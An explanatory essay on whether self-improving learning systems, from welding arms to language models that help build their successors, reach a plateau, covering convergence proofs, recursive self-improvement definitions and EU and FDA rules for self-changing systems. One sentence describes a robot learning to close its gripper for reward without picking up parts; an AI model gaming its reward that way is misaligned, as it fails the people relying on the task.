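# Whether self-improving machine learning systems reach a plateau, and what that means for their predictability

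## What it means for a machine to finish learning

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting its own settings in response to data or experience, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Many such programs improve for a while and then stop. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that help build better AI systems will also stop improving, and about how predictable they would be if they didn't.

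Self-improving machines range from factory welding arms to large language models. A welding arm in a car factory lays the same seam thousands of times. After each pass, a sensor measures how far the torch strayed from the planned path, and the controller corrects the next pass a little. Large language models are programs that produce text and computer code after training on enormous amounts of both, and some now help write the software behind their successors. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026.

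The arm seems to be done learning when the torch follows the path as closely as the motors and joints allow. It is harder to say when the language model is done, because "done" could refer to the model, its successor or the whole line of models.

### The training loop

Both machines learn by repeating the same loop. The system acts, something measures the result, and a rule adjusts the system's settings so that the next attempt should be better. The arm welds, the sensor measures the error in millimetres, and the controller shifts the path. A language model in training predicts the next word of a passage. The training program measures the probability the model gave to the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

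The measuring step needs a yardstick. This is the objective, the quantity that engineers train the system to raise or lower, such as positioning error or, for programs that learn by trial and error, reward. The optimum is the best value that the objective can take. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole problem in one line:

$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e)$$

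Here λ is an agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The letter e stands for the environment, and v for performance, such as average reward per step. The task is to find the agents that perform best in the available set, Λ. So an optimum is always specific to one environment and one set of available agents. Stiffer joints or a different car door would give the arm a new optimum. The optimum also changes when a language model's successor has a different design, which is one reason the arm is a poor guide to the language model.

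### Convergence, plateau and ceiling

Suppose the arm starts 2 millimetres off and each correction halves the remaining error. The error falls to 1 millimetre, then 0.5, then 0.25, and after ten corrections it is about 0.002. The corrections shrink too. This is convergence, in which a system's changes shrink towards zero so that its behaviour settles. Mathematically, a sequence converges to a value if, for any margin, however small, every term after some point stays within that margin of the value.

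A machine keeps working after it has converged. In *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015), which studies programs that learn to find their way, the run continues forever, and the program keeps using a final policy (its rule for choosing actions) that no longer changes.

A plateau is a period in which measured performance stops rising, whatever the reason and whether or not the system is still changing. A chess player who tries new openings all year and still wins half of his games is on a plateau, though his play has not converged. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines convergence separately for behaviour and performance. An agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of internal states needed to describe its future behaviour can shrink no further. Its performance has converged when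 that performance can change only if the agent's internal state changes. Because a plateau concerns measured performance, the test itself can cause one. Anthropic notes that in two years models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores on SWE-bench, a standard set of software repair tasks. After that, the score has almost no room to rise, even if the models keep improving.

A ceiling is a stronger claim than a plateau because it means performance *cannot* pass a certain level under stated conditions, such as a given method, dataset or amount of compute (computing power). In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct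 answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They came close to the ceiling of this one experiment, but that is not evidence of a general limit on what such agents can do. Nor is it evidence of general success, since the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Researchers have mostly pictured learning as the search for a solution. On this view, a program that has mastered the board game Go has finished learning. Abel and colleagues instead treat learning as endless adaptation. They prove that any agent can be described as searching through a set of simpler behaviours. Either the agent settles on one of them for good in at least one possible course of events, or it never settles. They define continual reinforcement learning as the problems in which the best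 agents never settle. Yet their performance measure has a fixed upper bound, so even an agent that keeps changing forever cannot keep improving forever by more than vanishing amounts.

### Why a learning curve goes flat

A learning curve plots performance against practice. It can level off because the learner has reached the optimum. A child who has worked out noughts and crosses never loses again, and more practice will not help.

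Performance can also level off because the learner is stuck. Someone who has typed with two fingers for twenty years gets slower with any small change of habit. Using ten fingers would be faster, but only after weeks of slower typing. Mathematicians call such a position a local optimum, where no small change helps although a better position exists further away.

A system may also stop improving because it has run out of data or useful feedback. Similarly, a cook whose guests politely praise every dish cannot learn from them which sauce is better.

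And sometimes a person has simply stopped the training. A pupil's French stays where it was in June because the course ended in June.

These cases look alike on a graph but differ in how they respond to intervention. Lessons will revive the pupil's French, honest criticism from guests will help the cook, and the typist has to start again with a different method, but nothing will improve the child's noughts and crosses. A flat curve by itself is therefore weak evidence that a system has reached a fundamental limit.

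### Fixed weights

The language models that people use every day have normally stopped training. The developer trains the model, fixes its weights and releases it, and the weights do not change as the model answers questions. An AI agent combines a model with a scaffold, which is a program that supplies instructions, tools and memory. Because the model's weights are fixed, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) argues, such an agent is in practice "as capable on its last day as it was on its first".

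One study tested an AI agent on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, each attempted four times. Without a memory, the agent's success rate stayed flat from round to round. The researchers then let the agent write a short rule for itself after each conversation and look up its rules later. With Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, the success rate over the four rounds was 1.6 times the flat baseline when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct steps after a failure. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the later rounds repeated the same tasks, so part of the larger gain is probably recall of answers the agent had already seen. Still, the result shows that whether a system has stopped learning depends on what counts as part of the system, since the agent kept learning through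 its notes while the model's weights stayed fixed.

Tablan and colleagues give three reasons not to let the weights change too: the cost of training equipment, the risk that new training wipes out old skills, and the need to repeat the safety checks after every update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the repeated checks as the main burden. Benchmark reports, results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights, so once the weights change, they describe a model that is no longer in use. There are exceptions in research. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that updates a model's weights during use. On their test task, it forgot less than a model that only kept its past experience in its prompt.

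For now, learning "without end" mostly happens across a series of models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. Each model's training run ended, but the series has continued so far, and models now do part of the work of extending it.

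### Learning, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

The welding arm learns, but engineers wrote its correction rule and the rule never changes. In self-improvement, a system produces changes to its own weights, prompt, code or training data that raise its performance. The arm's controller would do this if it rewrote its correction rule and welded better as a result. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each gain must also raise the system's ability to make further gains, so the new rule would also have to make the controller better at finding rules. Humans may still take part in the process.

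The idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI) goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with distinguishing improvements in a system's capacity to improve from gains on a task. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sorts systems similarly, by whether a change vanishes after one task, persists into later ones, or alters the procedure that makes and selects future changes. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, points out that running an optimiser many times does not qualify as RSI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the loop may run through people, AI agents, automated tests and hardware together, with no single program rewriting itself, but that growing AI participation alone does not demonstrate RSI. By that standard, AI's 80% share of Anthropic's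 code is little evidence of RSI.

Laboratories and researchers disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the competing definitions in a research note. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI improvement. The researcher Nathan Lambert uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's essay requires an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that essay, has since used both a "maximalist" and a "prosaic" version (Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In the prosaic version, the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speedup compounds.

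Whether the same facts count as recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on how the term is defined. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) mainly found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one, mostly thanks to AI, while human researchers stayed in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.) If any feedback counts, RSI is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. If RSI means full autonomy, it has not begun in any publicly known system.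 *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found none that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. If RSI means growth that stays faster than exponential, a single year of faster progress cannot show whether it has begun.

The two METR researchers stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term for this reason. They instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's own contribution speeds up AI progress while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

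### Three things one may fail to predict

They say they want to forecast how capable AI systems will be and whether progress will accelerate. But "unpredictable" can mean that nobody can say in advance what a system will do, how well it will perform, or how fast it will improve.

An engineer can answer all three questions about the converged welding arm. Tomorrow it will follow the same path with the same small error, and it will get no better. Even with fixed weights, a language model is only partly predictable, so a plateau does not make a system predictable in every sense. In the bank experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 without a memory solved about 25% of the tasks per attempt, and the rate stayed flat over the rounds. Its level of ability is therefore easy to forecast, but no one can tell from that rate which words it will write to a particular customer or which account it will change by mistake.

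A system that improves steadily can still be predictable in some ways, as long as the pace holds, but the pace can change. Anthropic reports that the length of task that AI models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Over one year, the older trend multiplies that length by about 3.3 and the newer one by 8, so a forecast based on the older trend would have been less than half the true figure.

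Anthropic accepts that its rising curves could flatten, though it thinks this unlikely. Will systems that help to improve themselves reach a plateau? If they do, will it be because they have reached an optimum, got stuck short of one, run out of data or feedback, or been stopped by people? If they keep improving, when, if ever, would people become unable to predict their actions, abilities or rate of improvement?

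## Why a learning industrial robot settles on an optimum

In the early 1980s, industrial robots repeated whatever an operator had shown them. Suguru Arimoto's 1984 essay *ロボットは学習できるか* ("Can Robots Learn?") describes the two usual ways of teaching a robot a movement. The operator either led the arm through the movement with a joystick near its tip, storing the arm's posture at the important points, or steered it from a control panel. If the arm sagged 3 millimetres below the path on its first run, it would sag about as far on its thousandth.

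A machine can learn to cancel an error that repeats this consistently. In *Bettering operation of dynamic systems by learning*, Arimoto, Kawamura and Miyazaki (1984) turned this idea into a theory of control. They called it a "betterment process", and engineers now call it iterative learning control. The theory assumes that the machine can repeat its movement easily and quickly, and that every attempt starts from the same physical conditions.

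### Correcting the next attempt

The welding arm's controller learns by using the error at each moment of one pass to correct its commands for the next. *Proposal of Betterment Process* (1986), by Kawamura, Miyazaki and Arimoto, explains that engineers often don't know a machine's exact physical parameters, such as its friction, so they cannot easily calculate which commands would produce the movement they want. The controller finds them through repetition instead. Their *Learning Control of Motion for Robot Manipulator* (1986) shows that the method works on a robot arm whose parameters are unknown.

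In its simplest form, the correction rule is

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + L\,e_k$$

Here u is the command, e is the error, and k counts the attempts. L is the learning gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Now take a very simple machine whose movement is always G times the command, and call the desired movement r. The error on attempt k is r − Gu, and inserting the corrected command gives the next error:

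$$e_{k+1} = r - G(u_k + L\,e_k) = (1 - LG)\,e_k$$

So every attempt multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − LG. Suppose G is 0.8, meaning the arm moves 0.8 millimetres for each millimetre of command. If L is 1, the multiplier is 0.2. A first error of 10 millimetres then falls to 2 millimetres, then 0.4, then 0.08.

With L = 3, the multiplier is −1.4. The arm overshoots and lands 14 millimetres away on the other side, then 19.6 millimetres away on the first side, and the error keeps growing until the arm hits something. Only one number in the controller has changed. Convergence therefore depends on the design, and engineers have to ensure it.

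| Learning gain L | Multiplier 1 − LG | Error after 1, 2 and 3 corrections (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 6, 3.6, 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2, 0.4, 0.08 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2.5 | −1 | −10, 10, −10 |
| 3 | −1.4 | −14, 19.6, −27.4 |

The error shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for this arm means a gain between 0 and 2.5. Mathematicians call a step a contraction if it always brings things closer together by at least a fixed proportion. *Fundamental Trackability Problems for Iterative Learning Control* (2022) describes the search for contraction conditions as a standard way to ensure that such a controller converges.

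The best gain in the table is 1.25, which is 1 divided by G. It inverts the machine's response, so a single correction removes the whole error. Real machines are less simple, but *Learning for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) reports that learning based on inversion converges within a few attempts. However, the engineer needs a good estimate of G. If the engineer assumes 0.8 and the true value is 1.6, a gain of 1.25 makes the multiplier −1. The arm then alternates between 10 millimetres too far and 10 millimetres too short for as long as it runs. To avoid this, engineers can measure the machine's response under many operating conditions, and on several copies of the machine, before they choose the gain.

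### Settling near the optimum

Engineers can also make the controller forget a little of its command each time:

$$u_{k+1} = Q\,(u_k + L\,e_k)$$

Q is a number slightly below 1. It allows for a somewhat larger mistake about G, but makes the arm less accurate. Suppose the target is 10 millimetres away, the first command is zero, G is 0.8, L is 1 and Q is 0.9. The error goes from 10 to 2.8, then 1.5, and settles at about 1.2 millimetres. The arm has converged, but its error will never reach zero, because on every attempt multiplying by Q now removes as much from the command as learning adds. In practice, engineers mostly apply this forgetting to fast vibrations, where they know the machine's response least well, and leave the slower part of the movement almost untouched.

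*Multivariable Iterative Learning Control Design Procedures* (2018), which uses an industrial printer as its example, works out the general case, in which L and Q act on whole movements instead of single numbers. In this case, the error can grow before it shrinks, even if the system converges. Suppose each correction halves the errors at the start and end of a path, but also adds ten times the previous start error to the end error. If the arm begins 1 millimetre off at the start and exactly right at the end, the end error becomes 10 millimetres, then 10 again, then 7.5, then 5, and continues to shrink towards zero. The arm converges, but on its early attempts it could hit a car door placed 5 millimetres from its path. Engineers therefore often require monotonic convergence, which means that the distance to the final state shrinks on every attempt.

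Random variation also keeps a real arm from reaching zero error. Suppose the arm from the first example lands about 0.1 millimetres off at random on each attempt. The controller corrects for the previous attempt's random shift, which is already gone, so the typical error stays near 0.13 millimetres. In *Learning for Skill Refinement in Robotic Systems*, Arimoto proves a version of this for robot arms, showing that the movements enter a neighbourhood of the desired one and remain in it. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how much the starting position varies and how strong the other disturbances are. If no command can produce the desired movement, for instance because the arm is too short to reach the end of the seam, repetition cannot bring the error to zero.

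The claim that a learning robot settles on an optimum is therefore only roughly true. With a better sensor or a different correction rule, the same arm might settle closer to its path.

### Robots that learn from reward

A welding arm has a planned path, so it can measure its error at every moment. A robot that picks parts out of a bin has no such path, because the parts lie differently each time. Its only feedback may be whether it grasped the part.

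Fanuc, one of the world's largest makers of industrial robots, was working on this kind of learning by the mid-2010s, first with the Japanese company Preferred Networks and then with the chipmaker Nvidia. MIT Technology Review's *Japanese Robotics Giant Gives Its Arms Some Brains* describes the method, called reinforcement learning. A neural network, a program with many adjustable weights, controls the arm and varies its movements. Training then makes the network more likely to repeat movements that bring the arm closer to a goal, such as picking up a particular object. The method appealed to manufacturers because technicians otherwise had to reprogram robots from scratch whenever production changed. Several robots could also practise at once and share what they had learned.

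Does such a robot converge? The best-known proof concerns Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each entry estimates how much reward the program will collect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

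This Q is an estimate of reward and is unrelated to the forgetting factor above. The program was in situation s, took action a, received the reward r and arrived in situation s′. γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves.

Like the welding arm's rule, this one adds a fraction of an error to the old value. Suppose the program's estimate for gripping a bolt by its head is 0.5. The grip succeeds, earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.55.

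Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, every entry in the table converges to its correct value with probability 1. There must be a finite number of situations and actions, each pair with its own entry in the table. Rewards must stay within fixed bounds, and γ must be below 1. What happens next may depend on chance, but only on the current situation and action, and the odds must never change. The program must also keep trying every action in every situation, without end. Finally, the step sizes for each entry must satisfy

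$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty$$

The first half of this condition ensures that the estimate can move far enough to correct any bad starting value. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet it because their sum grows without limit. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast. If each step closes that fraction of the remaining gap, half of the original gap never closes, and the learner converges on a wrong answer.

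The second half deals with luck, since a good grip sometimes fails and a bad one sometimes works. Each step adds some of that randomness to the estimate, and the squares of the step sizes determine how much builds up. The squares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to only about 0.64, so the randomness fades. With a constant step size, the estimate would keep fluctuating.

This proof also relies on a contraction. If the program could update the whole table at once, using exact averages, each update would multiply its largest error by γ or less. With a γ of 0.9, an error of 10 would become 9 or less.

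### What the proof leaves out

A real picking robot doesn't meet most of these conditions. If an arm has six joints and engineers divide the range of each into only 100 positions, the arm has a trillion possible postures. At one posture per second, it would take more than 31,000 years to visit each of them once, and the proof requires the robot to return to each one again and again.

Engineers use neural networks to avoid this problem. A network uses the same weights for many situations instead of keeping a separate entry for each, so practice with one bolt also helps with a similar bolt. But correcting the estimate for one situation then changes the estimates for others, and the proof no longer applies.

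A standard textbook example shows how this can fail. Situation A always leads to situation B, and there is never any reward, so the correct estimate for both is zero. The program has a single weight, w, and estimates A at w and B at 2w. Suppose it learns only from the step from A to B, with γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and w starting at 1. Its estimate for A is 1, but its target is 0.9 times its estimate for B, or 1.8, so it raises w to 1.08. This also raises the estimate for B, which moves the target further away. Each correction makes the error larger, as with the welding arm at L = 3, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

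Other conditions fail for more ordinary reasons. A camera cannot see a part hidden under another, so the result of a grip depends on things missing from the robot's description of the situation. The rubber pads on a gripper wear down, which changes the odds that a grip succeeds. Engineers often use step sizes that don't shrink in the required way, and they always stop after a finite number of attempts.

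Such robots can still learn, but nobody can promise in advance that they will settle, so engineers have to test whether they have. Even where a learner is proven to converge, the proof gives little information about how long this takes or how good the result is. Bruce Lee and Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania studied a standard method for controlling linear systems, the simplest models of a robot. They found that learning could need immense amounts of data even when every measurement was perfect, according to ASME's *Understanding the Limits of Machine Learning*. Matni adds that even the best controller performs poorly on a badly designed machine.

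Fanuc's plan with Nvidia also shows a simpler way to make a robot settle. A central computer would train the models and then send them to the robots. Each robot's control program would stay fixed until a new model arrived, like a released language model, whether or not the training had converged.

### What convergence depends on

The arm's formula and the Q-learning proof both rely on favourable conditions in the job. In the formula, the desired movement r is the same on every attempt. If r changes, the old corrections may be useless.

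The machine must also measure its error, or at least its reward, and the accuracy of those measurements limits how close it can get to the true optimum. If the sensor is off by 0.3 millimetres, the arm settles 0.3 millimetres from the weld path even though its readings show no error. Likewise, a robot rewarded for closing its gripper, whether or not it holds a part, could learn to close it reliably without learning to pick up parts.

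The objective is also bounded. A positioning error cannot be smaller than zero, and if a robot receives a reward of at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, its total discounted reward cannot exceed 10. But a bound alone does not make a machine settle, since the arm with L = 2.5 swings forever between the same two errors.

Finally, the environment has to be stable. Suppose wear pushes the welding arm another 0.1 millimetres off its path on every attempt. With L = 1 and G = 0.8, the arm settles about 0.125 millimetres off its path. It corrects its command on every attempt without getting more accurate, so its performance plateaus although its commands never converge.

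### Testing a machine once

A robot arm is much easier to certify once its movements have settled. An inspector can measure how far the arm strays and check that it stops when someone opens the safety gate, and the results will still apply next month, apart from the effects of wear. If the arm keeps altering its own movements, the results go out of date, as safety checks on a language model do when its weights change. A settled system can still surprise people in a situation that nobody tested, but the system on the factory floor is the same one that the inspector tested.

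European product law relies on this. A manufacturer assesses a machine against safety requirements before selling it. Under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, a later physical or digital change requires a new assessment if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change has to carry out the assessment.

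The Machinery Regulation covers machines that alter themselves, which it calls "self-evolving behaviour". Its list of higher-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess every product in this group.

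The group covers only systems that ensure a safety function. It would include a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the arm when one comes near, but not a controller that only refines the path of a weld. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Machinery Regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, and that its meaning has caused considerable debate. The wording leaves it unclear whether the term covers a system that was developed with machine learning but no longer learns once it is on sale.

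The Machinery Regulation also sets requirements for self-evolving machines in general. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise later from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software ensures safety, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. Even during the learning phase, neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation.

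The manufacturer has to show that the machine will stay inside a safe region while it changes, much as Arimoto's arm stays in a neighbourhood of its target. The machine does not have to converge. For a welding arm, the safe region is easy to define, since it can consist of a task, a space and a maximum speed.

### Which rules apply, and when

According to Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026), the Machinery Regulation entered into force on 19 July 2023, but most of it does not apply until 42 months later. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives that date as 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive governs the sale of machines.

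In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements apply, manufacturers of self-evolving machinery may have only the general safety requirements to work with. Detailed technical standards could help, but EUROGIP reported in July 2026 that standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation did not yet exist. In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards where those are available.

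The United States has gone further in planning for change, though for medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale, usually by judging one particular version. National Law Review describes AI software's ability to modify itself as the agency's main challenge in regulating it. If each improvement needed a new application, a manufacturer might leave a mediocre program unchanged.

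The agency addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-ray images, and its maker expects to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could describe this retraining and set the share of fractures that each new version must find. It would also consider whether better results on new scanners might come with worse results on old ones.

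Once the FDA has authorised a device with a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The April 2023 draft guidance covered changes the software makes automatically as well as those people make by hand, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Draft Predetermined Change Control Plan for Machine-Learning-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The current final version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced one from December 2024 in August 2025. The guidance does not itself create legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

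European law requires the manufacturer to foresee how the machine's behaviour might evolve, and the American plan must describe in advance each type of update and how to test it. This is manageable for a welding arm or a program that reads X-rays, because its task stays the same while it learns. If a fracture program began to look for tumours as well, a plan written for new scanners would not cover the change, and the maker could not rely on that plan to sell the new version.

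## Learning systems with no built-in stopping point

A learning system has no built-in stopping point if its target keeps moving, its opponents improve along with it, or it keeps producing new tasks for itself. It may then keep changing for as long as it runs, but it won't necessarily keep improving. A welding arm, by contrast, can finish learning because its path stays the same.

### Chasing a moving target

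Suppose a program forecasts how many loaves a bakery will sell each day, and demand grows by one loaf a day. Every evening the program moves its forecast a tenth of the way toward that day's sales. If the first forecast is exactly right, the next three are too low by 1, 1.9 and 2.71 loaves.

Call the fraction a, the daily rise d and the gap on day k e. Each evening the program removes a times the gap, and overnight demand adds d:

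$$e_{k+1} = (1-a)\,e_k + d$$

The gap stops growing when the correction is exactly as large as the rise, so when ae = d. It therefore settles at

$$e = \frac{d}{a}$$

With a = 0.1 and d = 1, the lasting error is 10 loaves. Once the error reaches that level, the program raises its forecast by one loaf every evening but is still 10 loaves short every day, so it keeps learning without getting more accurate. The same formula gives a lasting error of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 millimetres for the worn welding arm.

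A larger fraction would shorten the lag, but real sales also vary randomly from day to day, and the program would react more to that variation. If sales typically vary by 20 loaves around the trend, the errors are as follows.

| Fraction closed each day | Lag behind the trend | Typical random error in the forecast | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
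| 0.5 | 2 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20.0 |

At best, this rule misses the trend by about 8 loaves. The limit comes from the rule rather than the task, because a program that also learned the daily rise and added it to each forecast would have no lag on average until the rise itself began to speed up.

The shrinking step sizes that help Q-learning settle would be a bad choice here. For example, a program that weights every past day equally would be about 500 loaves short after 1,000 days. Abel and colleagues ran a test of this kind in a simulated grid world with ten versions, which had different walls and rewards. On each step, the world had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching version, and the programs got no signal when it did. One Q-learning program kept its step size at 0.1 while another reduced it towards zero. Over 250 runs, the program that kept its step size earned more reward on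 average.

### A definition of never settling

Abel and colleagues' formal definition starts from a set of simple behaviours called a basis, Λ_B. It might contain every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent λ *reaches* the basis if, after some possible history h, it behaves like a single member forever:

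$$\exists h\;\exists \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B\;\forall h' :\quad \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh')$$

Here h′ stands for anything that could happen after h. A continual learning agent switches among members of the basis and never reaches it. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if *all* of the best agents, Λ*, are continual learning agents, so no single member of the basis can be optimal.

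The answer depends on the basis. The bakery program never settles if the basis consists of fixed forecasts, since tomorrow's forecast is always a loaf higher, but if it consists of correction rules, the program had settled on "close a tenth of the gap" before sales began. This seems to make the definition arbitrary. Abel and colleagues reply that any such definition needs some reference set, and that in practice hardware and training methods leave designers little choice of which to use. That seems fair for a neural network of a given size, but the claim "this system never stops learning" is still incomplete until someone says what the system is searching through.

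They also prove that no general procedure can determine, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent will ever settle. Some cases are easy, such as the welding arm, but for learners in general, it may be impossible to tell in advance even whether they will stop changing.

### Opponents that improve

In self-play, a program practises against itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started from random play and knew only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

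For each position, a neural network estimated the likely result and gave every legal move a probability. AlphaZero then simulated possible continuations, mostly of the moves that looked promising, and used what it found to choose its move. After the game, training shifted the network's estimates towards the actual result and its probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured. Since looking ahead usually improves on a first guess, the network kept learning from play slightly stronger than its own.

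Silver and colleagues tracked progress in Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their score against each other. AlphaZero's chess rating rose steeply and then flattened. After 300,000 training steps, or four hours, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program. After 700,000 steps it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. That result corresponds to a lead of roughly 100 Elo points. So 300,000 steps took AlphaZero from random moves past Stockfish, and the next 400,000 added something like 100 points. (The comparison is rough, because the ratings come from games at one second per move and the match allowed a minute.)

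Part of the flattening comes from the rating scale. Strong chess players draw most of their games, which squeezes their ratings together, as Silver and colleagues point out. But chess also has a real ceiling. Its rules force every game to end, so in principle someone could work backwards from the final positions and label every earlier one as a win, a loss or a draw with best play. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw. If so, a program that plays perfectly can never lose, and more training won't let it beat another perfect player, though it could get better at setting traps for weak ones.

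Nobody knows how close AlphaZero came to that ceiling. Its training run in Go is weak evidence of the method's limit, because DeepMind had trained earlier Go programs for 100 times as long.

Self-play can also produce a cycle of strategies with no overall improvement. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by finding the best reply to its previous version. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats the one before it in every game, yet the fourth is identical to the first. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, accepted a new version only if it won at least 55% of its games against the best one so far. Each new version of the rock-paper-scissors program would pass that test by winning every game.

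The best strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, because no opponent can then gain an advantage. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that players approach such a strategy if they reply to the average of everything their opponent has played, rather than only to the latest move. This holds for any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Even then, the players' individual choices can keep cycling while their average settles. AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish are therefore better evidence of its progress than wins over its own earlier versions would have been.

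### Systems that set their own tasks

AlphaZero always had new opponents but never a new game. Researchers who study open-endedness want systems that keep producing new things, as evolution keeps producing new species. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this through an observer who watches a system's products, such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if there is always a product further ahead that is harder to predict:

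$$\forall t,\;\forall T>t,\;\exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier products always helps:

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and possible to learn from. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the viewer soon knows everything there is to know about static. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. An engineering student would find a series of aircraft designs new and instructive, but a mouse can learn nothing from them.

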